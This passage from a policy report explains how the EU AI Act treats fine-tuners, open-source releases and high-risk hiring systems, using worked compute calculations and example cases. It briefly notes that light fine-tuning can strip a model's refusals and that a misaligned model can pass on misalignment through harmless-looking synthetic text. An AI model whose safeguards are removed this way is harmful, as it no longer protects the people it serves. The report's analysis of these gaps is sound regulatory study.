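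So a hobbyist can't rely on the model being free. They can argue only that uploading it wasn't a commercial activity, and there is little guidance on that. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the European Commission writes that an open-source release "can" be a placing on the market, which implies that some releases are not. For the general meaning of "placing on the market", the guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, and to case-by-case assessment.

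Someone who uploads an adapter once, earns nothing from it and has no related business is probably outside the definition. The answer is less certain for a hobbyist who takes donations or uses the model to advertise consulting work. The firm in Case B is clearly engaged in a commercial activity, since its business is selling the model. The university lab in Case C can argue separately that the Act doesn't apply, because it excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. An open release that drug companies can build into products weakens that argument.

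Whether a fine-tuner's activity is commercial seldom matters, because nearly all fine-tuners use far less compute than the threshold described next. It matters more for a group that trains a model from scratch. A training run of 10^23 FLOP would take about 56,000 hours on one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, running at half its peak speed. That is too much for one person but possible for a volunteer community with donated hardware. The Commission would usually treat such a community's coordinator as the provider.

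A firm can also become the provider of a model it hasn't changed. If a developer clearly excludes the distribution and use of its model in the EU, and a downstream firm nevertheless builds the model into a product for the EU market, the Commission considers that firm the model's provider. For the hiring firm in Case B, the base model's licence could therefore matter more than how much the firm fine-tunes the model.

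### The one-third rule

The Act's preamble states that fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but the Act doesn't specify how much fine-tuning that takes. The European Commission considers a modifier to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

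For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute with the rule of thumb from Case A:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, counting a token again each time it is used. Two of the six operations come from running a token through the model, and the other four from working out how to adjust the weights. The Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. The main alternative is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved.

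The fine-tuned model has the same number of parameters as the original, so when the formula goes on both sides of the one-third rule, $P$ cancels:

$$6 \, P \, D_{\text{new}} > \tfrac{1}{3} \times 6 \, P \, D_{\text{original}} \quad \text{becomes} \quad D_{\text{new}} > \tfrac{1}{3} \, D_{\text{original}}$$

In effect, the rule treats a fine-tuner as the provider if they used more than a third as much data as the original developer did. The Commission preferred a relative compute threshold to a fixed one because training a model ten times the size on the same data takes ten times as much compute. A fixed threshold would have treated people who modify large models more harshly for doing the same thing.

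Many upstream developers don't publish their compute or their token counts. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, which is a third of 10^23
- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, which is a third of 10^25

The substitutes are strict. A model normally counts as general-purpose only above 10^23 FLOP, so a third of its true compute will almost always be more than 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer who stays below this lower substitute can therefore stop looking for the original model's compute.

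Some firms fine-tune a model through another company's online service and never hold the weights. In these cases, the Commission would assess who actually made the modification, and control over the weights may be an important factor. The company that runs the service could count as the modifier.

### The recipe adapter, worked through

Suppose the developer of the base model in Case A trained it on 15 trillion tokens, and the hobbyist makes three passes over the 10 million tokens of recipes.

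| | Calculation | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe adapter | 6 × 8 billion × 30 million | 1.4 × 10^18 | 30 million |
| Original training | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 15 trillion |
| Line if the original compute is known | one third of 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 5 trillion |
| Line if it is unknown | one third of 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | about 690 billion |

The hobbyist's training compute is below the ordinary threshold by a factor of about 170,000 and below the stricter one by a factor of more than 20,000. The three passes take about eight hours on the graphics card from Case A. The same card would need 21 years to reach the stricter threshold and about 150 years to reach the ordinary one.

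The image adapter in Case D is even further away. One image generator that the Commission examined took about 10^23 FLOP to train, while fifteen minutes of training on a good gaming card uses less than 10^17. The hiring firm in Case B would need hundreds of billions of tokens of CVs and job adverts, which no twelve-person firm has. The firm will very likely have duties because of its model's purpose, but not as the provider of a general-purpose model.

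A developer who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, and the copyright policy and summary of training content have to cover only the data used for it. These limits follow from the Act's preamble and are close to what Williams and colleagues suggested. A developer who releases the model openly may have even fewer obligations. But if the original model poses systemic risk, a developer who crosses the threshold has to notify the Commission and meet the full set of safety obligations.

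### How the line moved in 2025

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a working draft of April 2025, proposed a much stricter rule. It set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10^22 FLOP and the threshold for modifiers at a third of that, roughly 3 × 10^21, regardless of how much compute the original model had used. A modifier of the model in Case A would reach that threshold by training on just under 70 billion tokens, instead of 5 trillion. Some commentary still cites the 3 × 10^21 figure, but it comes from the draft and doesn't apply.

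No recipe adapter would have crossed even the draft threshold. The change from the draft to the final rule matters to a different kind of small developer, such as a university group that teaches an 8-billion-parameter model a new language by training it further on 100 billion tokens. This takes 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 2,700 hours on an H100, which a well-supported lab can pay for. Under the draft, the group would have become a provider if it placed the result on the market. Under the final rule, it has used only a fiftieth of the compute that would make it one.

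The draft also counted the compute used for the original training and the modification together. If a modification brought the total past the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the modifier would have taken on all the safety duties, even if they had contributed only the last 1%. The final guidelines have no such rule for modifiers.

In a footnote to the final version, the Commission explains why it raised the threshold for general-purpose models tenfold. The draft had relied on four example models, two of which took 2 × 10^22 FLOP or less. The Commission dropped the low-compute examples because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, and it considered such models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The threshold therefore rose for everyone partly because the Commission decided that small, non-commercial developers weren't the intended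 targets. This also gives some support to a lenient reading of "commercial activity", though a footnote about example models is a weak basis for a legal defence.

The Commission doesn't seem to have changed the numbers since. In April 2026, its frequently asked questions still included the one-third rule and both substitutes. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the end of July, still gives 10^23. It also dates the guidelines to both April and July 2026, which is probably a mistake rather than a sign of a new version. The Commission has said it may revise its approach as technology and the market change.

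### Merges, borrowed outputs and DNA

The one-third rule is based on the assumption that developers change a model by training it on more data. It works less well for methods of making a model that involve almost no training.

Merging is the clearest example. Averaging the weights of two 8-billion-parameter models takes about 16 billion operations, a negligible amount, yet the result may have a combination of abilities that neither parent had. The European Commission addresses merges only when explaining how to calculate a model's cumulative compute, the total that determines whether it passes the 10^25 threshold. That total includes the compute that went into the merged weights. For models without systemic risk, "training compute" covers only the operations that directly contribute to updating the weights. On the more natural reading, then, someone who merges two such models has used almost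 no compute and isn't a provider. If the second parent's training counted as part of the modification, the same person would far exceed the threshold for becoming a provider. People usually merge fine-tunes of the same base model, and the guidelines don't specify whether to count the shared training once or twice.

Long chains of modification are a related problem. Four firms could modify a model in turn, each using a tenth of its original training compute. Together they would add 40%, but none would have crossed the threshold alone. Few chains on Hugging Face can involve that much training, so this gap is mostly theoretical for now.

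A developer who trains on another model's outputs has to count the compute used to generate any synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including discarded samples, toward the cumulative total. The developer can leave out the compute used to train the model that generated the data. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters generates the hobbyist's 10 million tokens of recipes. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this takes 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, as much as the hobbyist's three training passes. If the hobbyist keeps only one recipe in ten, generating the same amount of usable data takes ten times as much compute.

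It isn't completely clear whether the developer of an ordinary model has to count any of this. Under the guidelines they don't, but the European Commission also refers to "cumulative" compute for the 10^23 threshold in its answers to frequently asked questions. Either way, the hobbyist is thousands of times below the threshold.

Distillation, where a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large one, is a more awkward case. Training a student with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of a larger model's answers takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1% of the general-purpose threshold. The student may be much more capable than other models trained with so little compute, because the compute-intensive learning took place in the larger model, whose compute doesn't count toward the threshold. The only safeguard is that an exceptionally general model counts as general-purpose even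 below the threshold, and a developer would have to test the student to find out whether this applies.

Case C shows a different gap. The formula puts Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters trained on 9 trillion nucleotides, at about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twenty times the threshold. But it produces DNA sequences, not language, images or video. The reason for including language doesn't extend to DNA, because people don't use DNA sequences to converse or reason about current events. This is true even though a DNA sequence is a string of letters and the Commission counts computer code as text. The guidelines treat models of weather and physical systems as out of scope on similar grounds.

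The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but only if the model is general-purpose. Unless the Commission decides that a genome model is exceptionally general, neither the general-purpose rules nor the systemic-risk rules apply to the lab in Case C, even though its model has the most serious potential for harm of the four cases in this report. This is true whichever organisms are in the training data.

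### Why the line is high, and what it misses

The Commission reasons that a modification that reaches the threshold of a third of the original compute will probably change the model so much that the original documentation no longer describes it. It will also have used enough new data to justify a separate copyright policy and training summary. The Commission expects modifications that use less compute to matter less. In a plain-language summary, it writes that fine-tuners become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", so that most developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. It expects few modifications to meet the criterion today and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

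The number of fine-tuned models is an equally good reason not to treat everyone who publishes one as a provider. The Commission would otherwise have to supervise a very large number of hobbyists, most of whose models hardly anyone downloads.

The main objection is that the compute used in a modification may have little to do with how much it changed the risks. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, by five compliance professionals (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), argues that the threshold may miss modifications that use little compute but substantially change how a model behaves. It cites a classification by Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg that counts fine-tuning, distillation and tampering with a model's parameters to remove its restrictions as substantial modifications. The experiments on refusals support this objection, since a single pass over harmless data often weakened a model's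 refusals while using far less than a third of the original training compute.

Because the compute threshold is only indicative, a developer who falls below it could in theory still become a provider. But the underlying test, which concerns generality, capabilities and systemic risk, doesn't cover removing a model's refusals very well either. Removing them makes the model no more general and arguably no more capable. The Act also defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced models, so an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model has no systemic risk to increase. The developer of the popular "uncensored" Qwen model would probably not become a provider under any of the three criteria, unless the base model is in the systemic-risk class.

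The objection is right about what the rule misses, but that doesn't mean the threshold should be lower. To catch the recipe adapter, the Commission would have to lower it by a factor of about 170,000, and it would then catch practically every published fine-tune, including all the harmless ones. No threshold separates adapters that have lost their refusals from those that haven't. The one-third rule is a reasonable way to decide who should write the documentation for a substantially new model. If lawmakers want small developers to check for lost refusals, they need a different kind of rule.

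Uncertainty about who counts as a provider also creates extra work. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sold chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4 under its own brand. The company had changed only the prompts and the documents that the model could consult, but it still wasn't sure whether it had become a model provider. It concluded that it hadn't, and kept technical documentation anyway. This precaution takes little extra effort for a company that needs such records for its own work, but it would waste the time of the hobbyist in Case A, who can settle the question with one multiplication.

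### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for any firm with a turnover below €500 million is therefore €15 million, far more than a small developer could pay, though the Commission has promised a proportionate approach.

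The Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other people's models. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No fine seems to have followed so far.

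Small modifiers are unlikely to be the next targets of enforcement. The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Its capacity is also limited. Stan (2026) noted in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

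Providers who placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and many popular base models fall into this group. Endal and colleagues point out that it is unclear what someone who substantially modifies such a model has to do in the meantime. The modifier's duties may cover only the modification, but the upstream documentation they are supposed to add to may not exist yet.

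## What the EU's open-source exemption removes and what it leaves

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the AI Act exempt providers of general-purpose models from some of their duties if they release the model openly. Few hobbyists need the exemption, because a fine-tuner below the one-third threshold has no provider duties. It matters more to a non-profit or small firm that trains a model from scratch. It also matters to anyone who builds on an open model, because it affects what the upstream developer has to tell them.

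### Duty by duty

The table follows the official text as of July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, together with Article 54.

| Duty | What it involves | If the model qualifies as open source |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | An up-to-date record of the design, training, data, compute, energy use and test results | Removed |
| Documentation for downstream firms | Capabilities, limits and technical requirements, for firms that build the model into a system | Removed |
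| EU representative | For providers outside the EU, someone inside it who keeps the documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office | Removed |
| Copyright policy | A policy for complying with EU copyright law, including authors' opt-outs from data mining | Stays |
| Public summary of training content | A completed copy of the AI Office's template | Stays |
| Cooperation | Working with the Commission and national authorities when they use their powers | Stays |

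Article 53(2) lifts only the two documentation duties, so the provider of an open model still has to cooperate with the authorities. Guides to the exemption tend to leave out this duty.

Models with systemic risk get no exemption because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, transparency and an open licence aren't a sufficient reason to excuse their providers.

For safety, the most important duty the exemption removes is the duty to document testing. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models only have to document their testing, so under the exemption the provider of an open model doesn't have to record whether anyone tested it. The remaining duties, a copyright policy and a training summary, mainly help authors and publishers, and a developer could complete both without running a safety test.

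### The licence and the usage information

To qualify for the exemption, a licence has to let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The European Commission considers a licence outside the exemption if it lacks any of these rights. The Commission allows developers to verify users' identities before a download, as long as the check doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. The licence can also require users to credit the developer or to keep the same terms when they pass the model on.

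Common permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT probably qualify for the exemption, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide Hugging Face published with Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Non-commercial and research-only licences do not qualify, nor do licences that require companies to buy a separate licence once they have a certain number of users. The guide gives OLMo 2 as an example of a model with the exemption and Meta's Llama 3-8B as an example of one without it.

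University labs sometimes forbid commercial use to keep an experimental model out of products. Under these rules, that restriction disqualifies the model from the exemption, but it also supports the lab's argument that it isn't supplying the model commercially, in which case it wouldn't need the exemption. Developers who fine-tune a base model with a restrictive licence usually can't give others more rights than they received, so they presumably can't qualify for the exemption even if they want to release their model openly.

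The developer also has to publish the weights, a description of the architecture and information about usage. The Commission expects the usage information to cover at least the types of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and what someone needs to integrate it into a system. The exemption therefore replaces two long documents with what amounts to a short public model card. A developer who uploads a file with no description doesn't qualify.

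### Licence clauses that forbid harmful uses

Some developers choose a responsible-use licence, which makes the model available to everyone but forbids particular uses, such as harassment or unsupervised medical diagnosis. These licences fit the exemption badly because the Commission's guidelines first rule out all restrictions on use except those about attribution and onward distribution, but later permit specific safety terms against uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such terms must be proportionate and objective, and not unfairly target particular groups of users.

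The second passage is easy to miss. The Hugging Face guide lists acceptable-use restrictions among the terms that disqualify a licence, then mentions the exception. *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, a summary of the same rules by the law firm Slaughter and May, doesn't mention the exception.

The scope of the exception is mostly guesswork. A clause against designing pathogens would very likely be allowed because it is specific and addresses an obviously serious risk. A clause against "any harmful or unethical use" is probably too vague. A clause that excludes police forces could go either way, since it may protect fundamental rights but also singles out a category of users.

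A clause meant to prevent harm can therefore make a developer lose the exemption, which gives cautious developers a reason to delete it. The practical damage is limited, however. A developer who loses the exemption can still release the model, but has to write the documentation and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative. A licence clause is also a weak safeguard, because people who intend harm can ignore it and the developer of an open model can rarely identify them. Even so, the law shouldn't discourage a precaution that developers can take for free. The Commission could mostly solve the problem by publishing a few clauses it accepts.

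The same conflict came up during work on the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures that providers can follow to show that they comply. An earlier version of its documentation form required providers to have an acceptable-use policy. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) reports that "none exists" became a valid answer after open-source advocates gave their views.

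The university lab in Case C has the best reason to forbid dangerous uses, and it can do so without losing anything, because a genome model probably isn't general-purpose and so doesn't need the exemption. The hobbyist in Case A can also add a clause against, for example, extreme dieting advice. The conflict between restricting uses and keeping the exemption mainly affects developers of larger open models, whose licence terms often apply to everyone who builds on those models.

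### Payment, donations and personal data

The last condition is that the developer doesn't monetise the model. This condition comes from the European Commission's *Recital 103*, in the Act's preamble, and covers some uses of personal data as well as money. Putting a model in an open repository doesn't by itself count as monetisation. The table applies the condition to common ways of funding or controlling a release. The answers for donations and early access are inferences, because the guidelines don't mention either.

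| Practice | Does the exemption survive? |
|---|---|
| Optional paid support for a free model | Yes |
| Support that users have to buy to get access | No |
| Free for academics, paid for companies | No |
| Available only on the developer's own site, which shows paid advertising | No |
| Collecting users' details solely for the model's security | Yes |
| Collecting users' details for marketing | No |
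| Voluntary donations | Probably |
| Paid early access | Probably not, until the free release |

The Commission's guidelines differ from the preamble in two places. They are more lenient on technical support, which the preamble treats as a form of monetisation without distinguishing optional from compulsory support. They are stricter on personal data. The preamble allows developers to use such data to improve security, compatibility or interoperability, while the guidelines allow it only for security and rule out any financial gain.

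The test is whether a developer requires payment in exchange for the model. A donation button should therefore not affect the exemption, since people can download the model without donating. If donors receive a password for the newest version, the developer is charging for that version.

Paid early access causes more trouble. Suppose a developer gives subscribers a new model a month before everyone else. During that month, other people can't obtain it freely, so the release fails the licence test as well as the money test. The first sale also places the model on the market, so the full duties apply from that day. The exemption presumably becomes available at the free release, but the developer should already have written the documentation by then. The guidelines allow paid premium versions alongside a free model, and the developer could try to describe the new model as one. That argument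 seems weak if the new model is a separate general-purpose model, because the exemption depends on how the developer releases that model.

The Commission gives very small firms some relief by disregarding payments between microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees and at most €2 million in annual turnover or assets. The twelve-person firm in Case B is too large to qualify.

Money also affects whether a developer needs the exemption. The Hugging Face guide quotes the Commission's handbook on product rules, under which occasional supplies by hobbyists or charities are in principle not commercial. It also cites the preamble to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which doesn't treat open-source software as commercial if its makers don't monetise it. If authorities take the same approach to AI models, many people who don't monetise their models won't be providers and so won't need the exemption.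 It would then mostly benefit companies and well-funded non-profits that release models as part of their business.

### What a fine-tuner writes in the training summary

The European Commission published its template for the training summary in July 2025. It begins with general information about the provider, the model, and the kinds and approximate amount of data. The main part lists the data sources, grouped into public datasets, data from commercial or other private sources, web pages, users' data and synthetic data. For web pages, a provider names the domains that supplied the most content, normally the top 10%. Small and medium-sized firms need to name only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The last part covers how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

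A fine-tuner who counts as a provider has to describe only the data used for the modification. Suppose a group of universities takes an 8-billion-parameter model that was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, using about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and trains it on another 900 billion tokens of Polish, Czech and Slovak. This takes about 24,000 hours on one H100. Because it exceeds a third of the original compute, which corresponds to 800 billion tokens, the group becomes a provider if it places the resulting model on the market.

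The group's summary would name the base model and give the sources of the 900 billion tokens. It might list two public web datasets, a newspaper archive that the group licensed, the domains it crawled most, and machine translations, with the name of the model that produced them. In its copyright policy, the group could commit to having its crawler obey the machine-readable files in which site owners opt out of data mining.

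The summary lists sources but includes little about their quality. A reader who sees a health forum listed can't tell whether its advice was good. The entry on synthetic data may have more safety value, because a misaligned model can pass on its misalignment through text that looks harmless. A reader who knows which model generated the text at least knows where to look if a problem turns up later.

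### Open systems and open components

The exemptions in Articles 53 and 54 apply to models. Under the Act, an AI system is a model combined with other components, such as a user interface, that make it usable. The current text of Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems from the whole Act unless they are high-risk, fall under the prohibited practices in Article 5, or are subject to the transparency rules in Article 50.

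Osborne concludes that the exemption covers only minimal-risk systems, which have no duties under the Act anyway. This is almost right, but providers of all AI systems have to support their staff's understanding of AI. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that legislators softened this duty in the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the Act. Article 2(12) presumably lifts the duty for open-source systems, but that relieves their providers of little.

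If the hobbyist in Case A turned the recipe adapter into a commercial cooking chatbot, an open licence would not remove the duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The rules on hiring systems would still apply to the firm in Case B even if it published its code and weights.

Openness also gives little protection to the makers of tools for sexual deepfakes. The Omnibus added to Article 5 a ban on systems intended to generate intimate images of real people without their consent, and on systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. According to the preamble, an open-source release affects which corrective measures are reasonable once someone reports misuse, since a developer can't recall downloaded files. The anonymous uploader in Case D might have a better argument than openness, because an adapter has no interface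 and does nothing without a base model, so it may not be a "system".

A developer can also supply one part of somebody else's high-risk system. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the supplier and the system's provider to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of open-source tools and components other than general-purpose models are exempt, though the European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages them to publish model cards and data sheets.

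Suppose the hiring firm in Case B uses two open-source models, a small one that extracts dates and job titles from CVs and a general chat model that the firm fine-tunes to rank applicants. The small model's developer owes the firm nothing. The chat model's developer doesn't have to write documentation for the firm under Article 53, but seems to owe it a written agreement under Article 25 once the high-risk rules apply. Such an agreement seems hard to arrange, since the developer may not know that the firm exists. A court could sensibly decide that publishing weights isn't "supplying" them under Article 25, but then the explicit exclusion of general-purpose models from that article's open-source exemption would have very little effect.

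### Can openness replace the paperwork?

The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models support research and economic growth, and that they are already transparent because anyone can inspect them. The second reason implies that the public loses little from lifting the documentation duties.

Anyone who has a model's weights can test it, and an independent test is usually better evidence than a developer's own report. Researchers could compare published medical models with their general-purpose counterparts because the weights were public. The documentation that the Act requires for closed models goes to authorities and business customers, and outside researchers may never see it.

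Outsiders can't tell from a model's weights which texts the developer used, which tests it ran, or which problems it noticed and left alone. The Commission accepts this argument for training data, which is why the copyright policy and public summary are still required, but doesn't apply it to test results. The distinction is defensible, because outsiders can repeat a test but generally can't reconstruct a dataset. Still, publishing test results would avoid wasted work, since a hundred small firms building on a model wouldn't each have to repeat an afternoon of testing that the developer had already done.

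Outsiders also test only the models that interest them. The models they ignore usually have few users, which makes this less of a problem. It is a bigger problem for specialist models with few but important users, and for risks that depend on the training data. Someone who downloads a genome model can't tell from the model itself which viruses its developers included in the training data, and may have to find out by testing it for a dangerous ability.

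Supporters of open source have made related complaints. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, argues that the Act interprets open source AI narrowly. A developer can qualify for the exemption without releasing any training data, so others may be able to use and modify the model but not reproduce it. Hugging Face has an interest in light rules for open models, but its comments on a draft of the Code of Practice, *EU AI Act* (2025), warned that weaker transparency requirements were a concern for smaller actors.

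Mozilla's *The EU's AI Act at One Year* (2025) supports the rules on large developers partly because they keep due diligence from falling entirely on smaller firms further down the chain. The exemption partly works against that aim because it reduces paperwork for large companies whose models qualify, as well as for small open-source developers. Small firms that build on a large company's exempt model then have to do more of the due diligence themselves.

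If the base model in Case B is closed and comes without documentation, the hiring firm has grounds to report the model's provider through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). If the model qualifies for the exemption, the missing documentation isn't a breach, and the firm has to rely on the model card and its own tests.

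## Duties set by use and relief set by company size

The hiring firm in Case B uses far too little compute to become the provider of a general-purpose model, but it will still have the heaviest legal duties of the four developers. These duties come from the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, under which a narrow purpose can add duties. They apply regardless of the firm's size, but some are easier to meet because the firm is small.

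### A purpose on the list

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment under existing EU law, or a safety component of one. Such products include lifts and many medical devices. A system can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, credit and policing. The employment entry includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, such as those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

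Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), only a system's intended purpose decides whether it is on this list, regardless of how much compute it uses. A general chat model can rank applicants if someone pastes in their CVs, but a developer who doesn't offer it for hiring hasn't made a hiring system. The firm in Case B makes one by fine-tuning the same model on past hiring decisions and selling it to employers. Its product is subject to heavier duties than the chat model, even though it does less.

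This makes sense if the aim is to protect people who have no say in which system judges them, because a hiring model's purpose is a good guide to whom it could harm. Purpose is a much worse guide for the genome model in Case C. Biology isn't one of the eight areas, and the Commission can only add uses within those areas, so covering the genome model would require new legislation. The recipe adapter in Case A isn't on the list either, which seems right.

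A developer largely sets the intended purpose in writing. The AI Act's definition, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A firm that advertises a hiring tool therefore can't avoid the duties for hiring tools by adding "not for hiring" to the manual.

An honest one-sentence disclaimer in the manual could still save a small developer weeks of work. If a customer turns a tool that tidies up CVs into a system that ranks them, the customer becomes the provider of the new system, and the tool's developer normally has to supply documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, the developer has no such duty if they clearly specified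 that nobody should turn the tool into a high-risk system.

### What the hiring firm has to produce

The firm is the provider of the hiring system, and the employers who use the system are its deployers. The firm needs nearly everything in this table before the first sale.

| Item | What it means for a hiring model |
|---|---|
| Risk management | A record of foreseeable risks, such as rejecting qualified women more often, with the tests and measures for each |
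| Data governance | Where the CVs and past hiring decisions came from, what they leave out, and how the firm checked them for bias |
| Technical documentation | The design, training, test results and monitoring plan |
| Logs | An automatic record of events, so that someone can trace a problem later |
| Instructions | The purpose, accuracy and known limits of the system, for employers |
| Human oversight | A design that lets a recruiter understand, ignore or overrule a ranking |
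| Accuracy and security | Appropriate levels of both, with the accuracy figures in the instructions |
| Quality management | Written procedures for design, testing, data, complaints and who is responsible for what |
| Conformity | An assessment against the requirements, a signed declaration, a CE mark and an entry in an EU database |
| After the sale | Monitoring, and reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days |

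The definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking that discriminates against applicants could count as one even if the employer is happy with it.

The Act lets the provider of a hiring system carry out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside auditor. This saves a small firm a lot of money, but it makes the assessment weaker evidence of compliance because the firm chooses the tests, interprets the results and signs the declaration. An authority might not look at the file until someone complains.

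Checking for bias also requires data about the applicants. The firm can compare results for men and women fairly easily, but EU privacy law gives its strictest protection to data on ethnic origin and disability. The amended Act allows a provider to use such data to find and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. The firm has to restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected. The amendment extends this permission to employers and to developers of systems that aren't high-risk, but doesn't oblige those developers to look for bias.

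### The postponed dates

Lawmakers delayed these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties would have applied to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The later date would probably apply to a two-person company whose model reads X-rays.

According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the postponement leaves the risk management, documentation and conformity duties unchanged, and they take considerable time to meet. Some of the help for small firms will also arrive late. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, only three months before the firm needs one.

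Under the transitional rule, if the firm lawfully sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same system without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The European Union doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a significant change. A firm that discovers bias in its rankings might therefore hesitate to fix it, because the improved version could need the full documentation. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a firm that sells to town councils can rely on the rule only until then.

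Until the new duties start, ordinary discrimination law still applies to employers. But that law mostly helps applicants who suspect discrimination and can find evidence of it, which is hard when they don't know that a model ranked them.

### The exception for narrow procedural tasks

Some systems on the list do something so minor that the full duties would be excessive. Article 6(3) exempts a system if it meets at least one of four conditions. The hiring examples below are inferences from the Commission's explanations:

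- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by the vacancy number on them.
- It improves the result of finished human work, such as the wording of an assessment that a recruiter has already written.
- It detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the company's hiring policy for the recruiter.

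"Narrow" has a stricter meaning here than it does for models. The Case B model only ranks applicants, so it is narrow in the ordinary sense. But ranking applicants isn't a narrow procedural task under the European Commission's draft, which excludes systems that score or rank data. The preamble's examples of narrow procedural tasks are structuring unstructured data, classifying incoming documents and detecting duplicates.

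The firm also fails to qualify for the exception because a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things like their likely performance at work. Ranking applicants more or less fits that definition. The rule also applies to profiling recruiters. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions might otherwise qualify for the exception, but it doesn't because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

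Adding a human to the process doesn't exempt a high-risk system from its duties, because human oversight is one of those duties. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, draws the same conclusion for recruitment tools that materially influence a decision.

The firm also cannot qualify for the exception by splitting its product into harmless-looking parts. A model that only extracts dates and job titles from CVs would probably qualify, but if it feeds the firm's ranking model, the European Commission would assess the two together. A different company that sells only the extraction tool, unconnected to any ranking system, might well be exempt.

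That company would still have to write down why the exception applies, show this assessment to an authority on request, and register the system in the EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form by two items. This is sensible for a small developer, who can write a few pages about why a tool is harmless instead of building a full compliance file. The interpretation comes from a consultation draft, though, and a provider who gets the assessment wrong has failed to meet obligations that do apply to it.

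### Who counts as small

The amendment added legal definitions for two groups of companies. It defines micro, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) as in Article 2 of the Annex to the Commission's Recommendation 2003/361/EC. Small mid-caps are the next size up, defined in point 2 of the Annex to Recommendation 2025/1099. The size limits in both definitions follow, with those for small mid-caps taken from Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

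| Category | Staff | Annual turnover | Or balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microenterprise | Fewer than 10 | At most €2 million | At most €2 million |
| Small enterprise | Fewer than 50 | At most €10 million | At most €10 million |
| Medium-sized enterprise | Fewer than 250 | At most €50 million | At most €43 million |
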